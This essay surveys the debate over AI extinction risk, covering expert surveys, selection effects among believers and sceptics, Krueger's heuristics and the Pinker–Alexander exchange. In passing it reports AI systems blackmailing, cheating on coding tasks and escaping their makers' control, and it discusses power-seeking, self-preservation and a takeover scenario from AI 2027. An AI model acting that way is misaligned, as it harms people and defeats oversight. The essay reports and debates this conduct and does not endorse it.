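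If 90 percent of criticisms of true ideas are bad, compared with 80 percent of criticisms of false ideas, then reading a bad criticism should raise confidence in an idea only slightly, while reading a good one should halve the odds that the idea is true. Someone following Arnold's method should therefore spend less time on typical critics and more on finding the best ones.

Noosphere89 also noted that in fields where a few people do far better work than everyone else, a small group that is right but hard to follow looks much like one misled by a selection effect. According to a passage Noosphere89 quoted, theoretical physics and pure mathematics are fields of this kind, but success in machine learning is less closely tied to intellectual ability because experiments and engineering matter so much. If so, neither the concerned nor the sceptical experts have much reason to assume that their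 opponents can't follow the arguments.

Bensinger had made a more general reply in 2023, in the comment that contains his map of incentives. He wrote that every widespread claim passes through some filter. For example, people probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but this doesn't make him worry that he can't judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. He thought that when people have argued about a question for decades and both sides have plenty of advocates, a selection effect usually means that it takes a few more minutes on Google to find the key arguments.

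That works for arguments somebody has written down. In the example with 60 percent acceptance, only 52 of the 922 sceptics hear the fifth step and reject it, and most of them probably won't take the time to publish a rebuttal. A reader who looks for a rebuttal and finds none should bear in mind how few people were in a position to write one. But Bensinger is right that the arithmetic doesn't refute any of the five steps, and a reader who can check one should do so.

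### Filters among sceptics

Sceptical circles lose people too. A researcher who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone may well leave computer vision for safety research, which leaves fewer worried people in the old laboratory. Bensinger thought that selection within machine learning was the most important filter. The field is much larger than the community worried about extinction, and it is where an intelligent outsider would naturally look for experts.

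But most people start out sceptical about AI extinction. They don't have to hear five rounds of argument to hold that view, and some have reasons not to listen to any. Sceptics' agreement is therefore also weak evidence, but mostly because many of them have never considered the matter.

Trammell's filter applies more strongly to detailed sceptical theories. A long argument that language models can't have goals, for example, will also lose listeners at each step, so the people who know it best will mostly be those it convinced. They too will find that most people who have considered any given objection think it is wrong.

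People can also leave after accepting the whole argument. Turner knew the case for catastrophe as well as almost anyone and believed it for years, but no longer uses LessWrong. A poll of the site's current readers would miss Turner's opinion, although a fair count of well-informed opinion would include it.

### Field's survey of experts

If the filter works as Trammell describes, experts who know the most about AI safety research should be the most worried. But the same would be true if the research contained good reasons to worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reported that experts who knew more about the research tended to be more worried, which is consistent with both explanations.

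Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 percent replied, and the final sample was 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also supported the study.

Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from ordinary machine learning and four from safety research, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety ideas included instrumental convergence (the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people). The share who had at most heard of the idea was 63 percent for instrumental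 convergence, 58 percent for scalable oversight, and a third for the alignment problem. Field writes in the abstract that 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the detailed results this is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements but, despite the paper's title, did not ask them for a p(doom). Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Thirty-five percent thought that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly.

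The answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals also tended to think they could turn it off and others exaggerated the risk. People who expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

Respondents who knew the safety ideas were less likely to be in the first cluster. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AI would be a mere tool, compared with 41 percent of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

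Field suggested that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, went further and cited the survey as evidence that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety ideas differs.

The survey can't show that familiarity leads to worry, because worry may also lead to familiarity. Field's list also included coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Only 8 percent of respondents knew the idea at least fairly well. Few people learn such a term by accident, so knowing it is close to proof that someone stayed for the later stages of the debate.

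Recruitment could also explain much of the pattern. Safety researchers were 9 percent of the sample, and 23 percent of the sample knew scalable oversight fairly well. If all the safety researchers knew it, they made up about two-fifths of that group. On average, safety researchers strongly disagreed that people can always turn AI off. If none of them agreed, and the others who knew scalable oversight agreed as often as those who didn't, about 25 percent of the group that knew it would agree. That would account for 16 of the 26 points between the 41 percent who agreed among those who didn't know it and the 15 percent among those who did, even if learning about scalable oversight changed no one's mind.

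One part of Field's study tested cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, and they spent at most a few minutes reading. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about what months of reading would do.

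### Other audiences

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, found an even weaker link than Field did. The correlation between familiarity with AI safety and wanting the field to give it more priority was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026, which Kestin followed with questions and counterarguments. Beforehand, people who had read a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates of the risk as people who had read little, with a median of around 50 percent. Afterwards, 9 of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little gave higher estimates and none gave lower ones. None of the ten self-described experts raised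 their estimates, and two lowered them.

This doesn't refute Trammell, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and newcomers who found the title absurd probably didn't come. Some people may also have left during the evening, since 40 of the 129 who answered the first survey did not answer the second. Kestin and Soares excluded those 40 from the main analysis, so if unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the reported increase is too large.

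A proper test would choose people at random and have all of them hear the whole case. Some forecasting experiments have approached this by paying participants, and a set of interviews by Vael Gates also came fairly close. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in early 2022, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 who responded to the first argument called it valid, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second. These counts are generous because they include people who also called the same argument invalid, but they happen to be close to the 60 percent in the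 example.

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded that researchers who had heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic, which is some evidence against the idea that these arguments mainly retain the gullible. However, Gates looked at many correlations, and a few would have appeared by chance.

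Gates also asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41 percent) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unconvinced or frustrated, and cautioned that the percentage was therefore too high.

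## Who answers whom, and the case for not answering

The researchers Gates interviewed had at least agreed to listen. Most experts who could assess the argument that AI could cause human extinction never hear it in full, and many of them have a good excuse. Well-known scientists receive odd claims every week. Few of these claims deserve much time, but finding out which ones do also takes time.

Suppose an expert comes across 200 strange claims a year, only one of them both true and important, and would need 20 hours to assess each. Assessing them all would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. If the expert first applies quick rules of thumb that eliminate 95 percent of the bad claims and half of the good ones, the total falls to roughly 210 hours. The one claim that matters then has only an even chance of being assessed, but the expert has time for other work.

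### Krueger's eight rules of thumb

In 2019 Krueger listed eight such rules that are usually reliable but that the case for extinction risk from AI seems to fail. He wanted to explain why machine-learning researchers had not given the subject "the time of day", and thought that on some level they might be right. He wrote the rules from the viewpoint of someone who had heard very little about the arguments, and thought many of the resulting reactions were based on misunderstandings.

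Three of the rules have lost most of their force since then. One was to distrust worries voiced only by non-experts such as Musk, Hawking and "the talkative crazy guy next to you on the bus". Its premise was already wrong in 2019, when Russell was worried, and became untenable once Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. Another appealed to daily experience, since a researcher whose own systems were "dumb as doorknobs" could hardly imagine one outwitting its maker. But by autumn 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. The third was that superhuman AI was too far off for anyone to foresee specific problems, which few people at frontier labs would still say.

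The poor record of Luddites is a better reason for doubt, though it is much better evidence against ordinary disasters than against extinction. Alarmists have greeted every new technology, and the world has mostly improved. But if a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so people would see a history without extinctions however lucky they had been. Krueger's rule about distrusting extreme predictions has the same limitation.

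He also listed the suspicion that the worry came from Hollywood, which Bengio once shared, and the complaint that nobody could describe concretely how the catastrophe could happen. An idea's origin is weak evidence of whether it is true. The complaint about concreteness is more reasonable, because people who can't explain how a danger would arise often haven't thought about it carefully.

The remaining rule is to distrust claims that nobody can test. A commenter on an EA Forum repost of the list pointed out that this combines two ideas. The first is that good research is hard without regular feedback from experiments, which had kept the commenter out of AI safety for years. The second is that you shouldn't believe anything until someone has verified it, which doesn't work for warnings. If someone says that lamb's blood on the door tonight will save your child, you have to decide whether to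 do it before you can find out if they're right.

Another commenter, who claimed to be one of the more senior researchers in AI safety, disliked the list. The commenter called the rule about non-experts a straw man, because Krueger knew that insiders were worried, and said this mockery made them less willing to discuss the subject. Someone else agreed that both sides could read the list and feel justified. The user who had reposted it replied that even the crude versions describe what many people believe, probably including Krueger's former colleagues.

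Krueger thinks researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect or know personally, but he was undecided about researchers who had only seen a few headlines about Musk. This modest standard is realistic about how people decide what to read, but it means a good argument may never reach a department where nobody knows anyone who believes it.

A bigger difficulty is that experts tend to use the same rules for dismissing claims. If 1,000 experts each had an independent 50% chance of dismissing a true claim, about 500 would look into it, but if they all apply the same eight rules, they may all dismiss it. Each expert can reasonably decline to investigate, but a field needs some people to check what everyone else is ignoring, much as Kitcher's scientists needed a few colleagues to work on the less promising method.

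### Answering the best-known book

Critics who do reply must first choose what to reply to. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or unifying text, so they answer Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they consider the closest to a canonical case. The three are hardly neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work. They begin by noting that their own critics expect their work to destroy the world.

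A book is in some ways a good target for critics, because readers can check the quotations and nobody can say that the critics invented the thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix, for example, lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that training gives AI systems alien drives. They include blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the antisemitic outbursts of Musk's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices, and that Hitler was human. This is a fair objection to the word "alien". But the theory that AIs have human drives is nearly as hard to refute as the theory that they have alien ones, because people have at some time done most of the bad things an AI might do.

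The book compares training an AI to evolution. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it becomes powerful. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can alter only the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns during its life. By contrast, gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too.

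They also dispute the book's claim that engineers will get only one try. They expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft today, can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, and in which people can notice and fix problems. Eight months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Both sides could claim to have expected this, because people survived the failure and could study it, but an AI system had also gotten out of its makers' control.

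The essay's title comes from its complaint that the book's theory can fit any evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would imply that any coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is a poisoner. The comparison leaves out the book's main reason for suspicion, which is that companies train chatbots to sound friendly. A closer comparison would be a coworker whose employer had paid a bonus for every kind gesture. Barnett and colleagues' more general demand is harder to dismiss, because they ask only for some prediction about present systems that could turn out wrong, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

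Several readers who replied on the EA Forum objected to this demand for evidence. One argued that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to reason about them in advance, and that when researchers produce bad behaviour in the laboratory, critics call the experiment artificial. Another thought the dispute over "alien" drives was irrelevant, since a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster just by being selfish. The second objection is stronger, because if human-like motives are dangerous in something with enormous power, showing that AI has them is not very reassuring.

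The same reader wished that Barnett and colleagues had tried to strengthen the argument before refuting it. A defender replied that somebody has to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's version because many people in the community believe it. Both aims are reasonable, but they call for different essays. The person who posted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the forum liked it but admitted to not having read the book.

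How much the essay should reassure a reader depends on why the reader is worried. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 15 percent, with 5 points from the route Yudkowsky and Soares describe and 10 from others, such as governments gradually handing control to machines. If the essay convinces this person completely, their estimate should still be about 10 percent. Barnett and colleagues conclude by contrasting specific, manageable risks with a very high probability that everyone will die. Hinton, Musk and Amodei fall between these two views, with estimates of 10 to 25 percent, and an answer to the most extreme book does not address much of their position.

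Some critics think it is a mistake to answer any version of the argument for AI existential risk. Ball argues that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities, and many AI ethics scholars agree.

### Critics who take the risk seriously

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, first wrote out the argument in general terms rather than picking someone else's text to answer. The argument is that if people build superhuman AI systems, the systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and the systems will then probably be able to make the future bad. Grace looked for gaps in each step and, for many of them, described what the world might look like if that gap mattered.

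For example, the second step often depends on the idea that human values are so complicated that an AI would miss something essential. Grace pointed out that AI systems had learned to generate convincing faces, with no essential features missing, although nobody could write down exactly what makes a face look right. They might learn values equally well. On the third step, Grace argued that humans dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge and work together, so an AI that was cleverer than any individual might not be able to overpower everyone. Grace also thought the argument might prove too much, because corporations can do things no individual can and pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, yet they have not destroyed the world.

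After listing all this, Grace still considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. Few sceptics outside the field have examined the argument in as much detail.

Trammell's filter partly explains this, since most people who find the case weak leave before they reach its later steps. They also have little reason to come back, because someone who is sure the whole idea is silly gains almost nothing by learning which step fails. Someone who might spend a career on the problem has a strong reason to find out. For example, if the weak step is the one about power, a researcher worried about AI might switch from working on its values to studying how to keep it from gaining power.

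Insiders have a better audience too. LessWrong readers will finish a very long post and argue about its details, and they can't easily accuse Grace of not having read the literature. Even hostile critics often have some background in the subject. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, all worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, before they founded Mechanize.

But insiders seldom question what everyone around them takes for granted. Grace's version starts from the assumption that people have already built superhuman AI. A reader who doubts that "superhuman intelligence" is a meaningful idea will get less help from it than from an outsider who shares that doubt.

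### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker is such an outsider. He criticised AI catastrophe scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in 2022 he debated the subject in writing with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an admirer of Pinker's books was sad to see that he still showed no familiarity with basic ideas such as instrumental convergence. Pinker is harsher in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he says that people worried about AI extinction share a "bad epistemic habit" of piling one dubious assumption on another.

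On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, anywhere and at any time. He wrote that Pinker had called people "paranoid and preposterous" enough and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. An audience would vote, and the stakes would be $5,000 against $1,000, according to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

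Pinker (2026) declined six days later with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they turn a complex issue into two sides, reward zingers, make people want to dominate each other, and have results that depend on who turns up to vote. Pinker had taken part in only one, on whether humanity's best days lay ahead, and the writer Malcolm Gladwell opened it by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much. He approved of bets, but thought they should be on predictions that somebody can check.

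Pinker also apologised for any offence and said that he admired Alexander. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most scenarios of doom, but distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. This answered only part of the complaint. Alexander had accused him of insulting a whole group, partly by promoting other people's posts that supposedly dismissed its fears as paranoid or as the result of being male and living unconventionally. Pinker had never called Alexander names, but his 2023 statement was about the habits of a community, and its members could reasonably take that personally.

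The letter then made four arguments. The first was that doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as a single power that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He also argued, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, that scenarios such as the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

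Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to be so reckless. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and legal liability.

In a published reply, Alexander agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one because California law forbids duels. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He then turned to the four arguments.

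Alexander answered the first by arguing that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering, which means that systems that are better at one skill are usually better at the others. He also mentioned *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because size has too many dimensions.

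Pinker's record helped Alexander's case. In 2022 language models sometimes failed to add one trophy to two, and the two men disagreed about whether larger models would stop making such mistakes. Alexander correctly predicted that they would. Pinker had already conceded in his open letter that he underestimated the technology, so the error hurt his position less than it might have. But someone who has been wrong about several generations of AI needs a good argument for expecting the next to disappoint.

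Alexander's evidence is stronger against one half of Pinker's argument than the other. If AI systems improve at almost everything together, it makes sense to call one more intelligent than another, but even a very intelligent system could still need experiments. A machine that outscored every human on every test might have to give a drug to patients and wait to see whether it worked, and such delays would give people time to react.

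The argument about domination has hardly changed since 2022. Most people concerned about extinction from AI rely on instrumental convergence. They expect an AI to seek power as a means to its other goals, not because it would enjoy ruling. Saying that AI has no lust for power doesn't answer them. Pinker would have to explain why money, computers or freedom from interference would not be useful to a capable system with a long-term goal. One possible answer is that its builders could limit its goals to the task in front of it.

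Pinker's (2026) second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, appeared on 23 November and was far longer, with an estimated reading time of 52 minutes. In it, Pinker turned Alexander's "Really? Really?" against him by using it as the heading above a passage from the scenario *AI 2027*. In the passage, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The scenario is a fairer target than the paperclip maximiser, because Alexander co-wrote it. Pinker adds that its authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. That was their estimate for the arrival of very advanced AI, and the killing in the passage he quotes comes three years later.

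Ridiculing a detailed scenario does little to refute the general claim. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 11 percent, even if the outcome is likely to happen in some way. This is awkward for people worried about AI, because one of Krueger's rules is to dismiss a danger that nobody can describe concretely, but a concrete description is easy to mock. But Alexander and his co-authors chose to publish the scenario as a forecast, so it is fair to ask how much of it they believe. Alexander puts the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three.

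Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, found "more evasion than quarrel" in the exchange. Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Robbins also identifies an easily missed disagreement. Pinker takes comfort from AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people provide, while Alexander expects people to hand over the control this gives them. That disagreement is close to a crux, and evidence about how much control companies and governments are giving to AI systems would bear on it.

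### Whether a public commentator owes an answer

Alexander's case for a duty to answer rests on what Pinker had already said. Pinker has told a very large audience that other people's fears are preposterous, and many readers will take his word for it. If he is wrong, those readers will bear some of the consequences. It seems reasonable to expect more from him than from someone like Krueger's busy researcher, who declines to listen but doesn't tell anyone else what to think.

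It would be unreasonable to expect Pinker to answer everybody. If 1,000 critics each asked for an hour, hearing them would take about half a working year. A duty to accept every challenge would also let the most persistent challengers decide how famous people spend their time. Alexander experienced some of this when podcasters and debating societies filled his inbox with offers to host the event before Pinker had replied.

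A more plausible duty is to answer the best objections somewhere readers can find them, or else to stop repeating the claim. Pinker largely met that standard in autumn 2026 by writing two essays for a named opponent. He has also discussed AI in friendlier company: by email with Hanania (*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*), in a public dialogue with the physicist David Deutsch that Walker hosted (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*), and on a podcast with Shermer (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, 2026). Such conversations can be useful, but they are unlikely to expose a mistake that host and guest share.

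People who warn of extinction also ration their time. On a live episode of Doom Debates, Shapira talked about raising $10,000 to get Yudkowsky back on the show, and offered callers an episode to themselves for the same price. A fee discourages time-wasters, but it also excludes serious critics who can't pay. Sceptics could fairly say that someone who warns of imminent extinction should be easier to question. Yudkowsky could answer, as Pinker might, that he has already written out his case and his replies to common objections.

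Pinker and Alexander agree that live debate is a poor way to find the truth. One problem is that the audience vote may depend more on who bought tickets and on the scoring rule than on what either man says. Suppose 800 people in an audience of 1,000 already side with Alexander. If the larger side at the end wins, Pinker has to convert more than 300 of them. If the side that gains more votes wins, Alexander can gain at most 200 and Pinker as many as 800.

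Still, in a live debate, an opponent or moderator can notice that a speaker has avoided a question and ask it again. Writers choose which sentences to answer, and few readers will go through two long letters to see what is missing. The exchange took nine weeks to reach Pinker's second essay, but a good moderator might have got to the dispute about who controls the electricity in twenty minutes. Pinker and Alexander could keep most of the advantage of a live debate, without the audience vote, if each sent the other five written questions and they published all the answers together.

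Alexander did not really ask for a debate to settle the facts, and his complaint about honour seems inconsistent with his earlier advice. Stafforini's *Steven Pinker* quotes an essay in which Alexander told readers not to worry about whether they respected Pinker after his remarks on AI, but to treat him as a "black box" that sometimes produces useful arguments, and to evaluate those. On that advice, Pinker's behaviour matters much less than whether AI depends on people in the way he thinks. But public insults affect who is willing to speak, so a person can care about them for reasons unrelated to whether any argument is true.

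Some people refuse debates because taking part would make the other side look respectable. The biologist Richard Dawkins has long declined to debate creationists because sharing a stage with a well-known scientist lets them claim that there is a scientific controversy. In 2008, an AI researcher could have given the same reason for not debating extinction risk, since a debate with a famous professor would have helped Yudkowsky's reputation far more than the professor's. That reason is much weaker now that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several labs have endorsed the worry. A sceptic who refuses to answer can no longer keep the claim obscure, and leaves undecided listeners to hear it from people who believe it.

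Not wanting to draw attention to the claim is also an inconsistent reason for refusing to answer critics after commenting on it publicly. Someone who calls it preposterous in a best-selling book has already drawn attention to it. The reason works better for people who want to discuss something else. If a scholar of biased policing software agrees to a debate on extinction, the audience will spend the evening on extinction instead of policing software, even if the scholar wins easily.

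## Whether money and career explain who warns

Listeners can't observe the motives of a lab employee, a professor or a campaigner who talks about extinction from AI, but they can compare what these people say. If money or career explains the warnings, people with different stakes should say different things, and a person's message should change after they gain or give up a stake. Critics of the labs and people who think insiders are afraid to speak expect nearly opposite results from these comparisons.

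| Comparison | If warnings pay | If silence pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff and university researchers | Lab staff sound more worried | University researchers speak more openly |
| One person before and after gaining a stake | Warnings begin or get louder | Warnings get quieter |
| One person after giving up a stake | Warnings fade | Warnings begin or get louder |
| Named and anonymous statements | People want their names on warnings | Many worried people withhold their names |

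These comparisons are hard to interpret because AI improved enormously over the same years. Someone who became more worried after founding a company may have been reacting to that progress.

### Researchers without shares

The best evidence about people outside the labs comes from AI Impacts, the research project Grace leads, which has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round and calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the previous round had 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In this survey, more than half of a mostly academic group saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad. Alexander adds that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. No company's share price rises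 when a professor answers a survey, so the advertising theory doesn't explain these answers.

How well the surveys represent the field depends on who replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2023 round in detail and says the others were very similar. For that round, Grace's team wrote to everyone they could contact who had published at one of five conferences or in one journal, about 20,000 people. They paid respondents $50, and 15 percent replied. Grace says tens of thousands of people didn't respond in 2024, so that year's response rate was probably below 10 percent.

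Each person saw one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The first asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely this was within 100 years, and the third asked how likely it was to result from people's inability to control AI. Everyone also got a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent for three of these four questions and 10 percent for the other. The 2024 result may mean that worry had grown, or it may partly reflect which version Alexander quoted. AI Impacts also suspects that many respondents have something other than literal extinction in mind.

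Worried researchers had more reason to answer the survey. If those who put the risk at 10 percent or more were only a third of the field but were twice as likely as everyone else to reply, they would make up half the sample.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against a bias that large. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn others, and they have no safety grants to protect. The differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure don't all bias the results towards worry. Women were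 about a third less likely to reply and gave less extreme answers, while people who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply but were more worried than average.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported another complaint, about how the survey framed its questions. Framing can change answers a great deal. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Figures of 5 or 10 percent are therefore not reliable measurements of the risk. But a test of motives compares groups, and a question that inflated everyone's answer equally would not change the differences between them.

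The survey is weakest as evidence for Alexander's claim that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at big companies. In 2023 academics and people in industry both had medians of at least 5 percent, so the worry wasn't confined to either group. But one median could have been 5 percent and the other 15, and "industry" covers far more than frontier labs. Testing the claim would require asking unaffiliated experts and experts at big companies the same question. The survey does make it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger, because so many people with nothing to sell take it seriously.

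Outside researchers have also begun to favour remedies that would hurt the labs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

### Amodei before he had a company

Alexander's other main argument is that lab leaders gave the "exact same warnings" before they had companies. His earliest evidence about Amodei is a conversation on 27 October 2013 about how MIRI should do its work. MIRI (2014) lists the participants as Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, the computer science student Jacob Steinhardt and Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

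Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) shows that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had no money in it, but it doesn't show him giving the warnings he gives now. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. Amodei doubted that an AI built from perceptual systems nobody fully understood "would necessarily be dangerous". Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI designed to produce smiling faces instead of happiness, which filled the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that whole class of failures implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the inside of an AI that only answered questions, while Yudkowsky expected it to be opaque at first.

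Amodei's public alarm grew along with his stake, as the critics would predict, but much of the growth came before he founded Anthropic in 2021. Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an employee at OpenAI, described working mainly on safety and hoped that rival organisations would cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that a coalition of labs should eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. This is one side's memory of an office quarrel, but by that account Amodei favoured coordination years before he had a company to protect.

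The open letters of 2023 are better evidence for the critics. TIME reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence extinction statement, which asked nothing specific of their companies. They did not sign the earlier letter calling for a six-month pause, which would have delayed their products. Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Amodei (2026) gives another reason for not pausing then in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for a company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

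### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun make a small natural comparison because they have similar expertise but different financial and career interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Bengio, a university professor, became an activist the same year. LeCun, who isn't worried about existential risk, runs an AI company.

LeCun has the most to lose from regulation and is the least worried of the three. On a simple reading, this fits the view that incentives favour reassurance. It doesn't fit the advertising theory well, because that theory implies he should be telling investors that his product is dangerously powerful. But LeCun was already a sceptic when he led AI research at Meta, so his present company can't have caused his opinion. Three people are also far too few to separate the effect of money from differences in judgement or temperament.

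Comparing each man with his earlier self is more useful. Bengio once attributed the worry to science fiction and later changed his mind, but he worked at the same university throughout, so a change of employer can't explain the shift. Hinton spoke out as he left Google, and Alexander's statement that neither man was affiliated with a major company is true of Hinton only after he resigned. Hinton's timing fits the view that jobs keep people silent, since leaving made it easier to speak, but he may also have left because his views had changed.

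Neither has had an obvious financial reason to keep warning. Fame might be a reason, but someone who needed ever more attention would probably raise his estimates. Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance of destruction between 10 and 50 percent. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

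### Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the overnight reach of his posts at more than 100 million people. The Indian newspaper Mint later reported 125 million views. Views include repeat views and people who scroll past, so fewer people than that read the warning.

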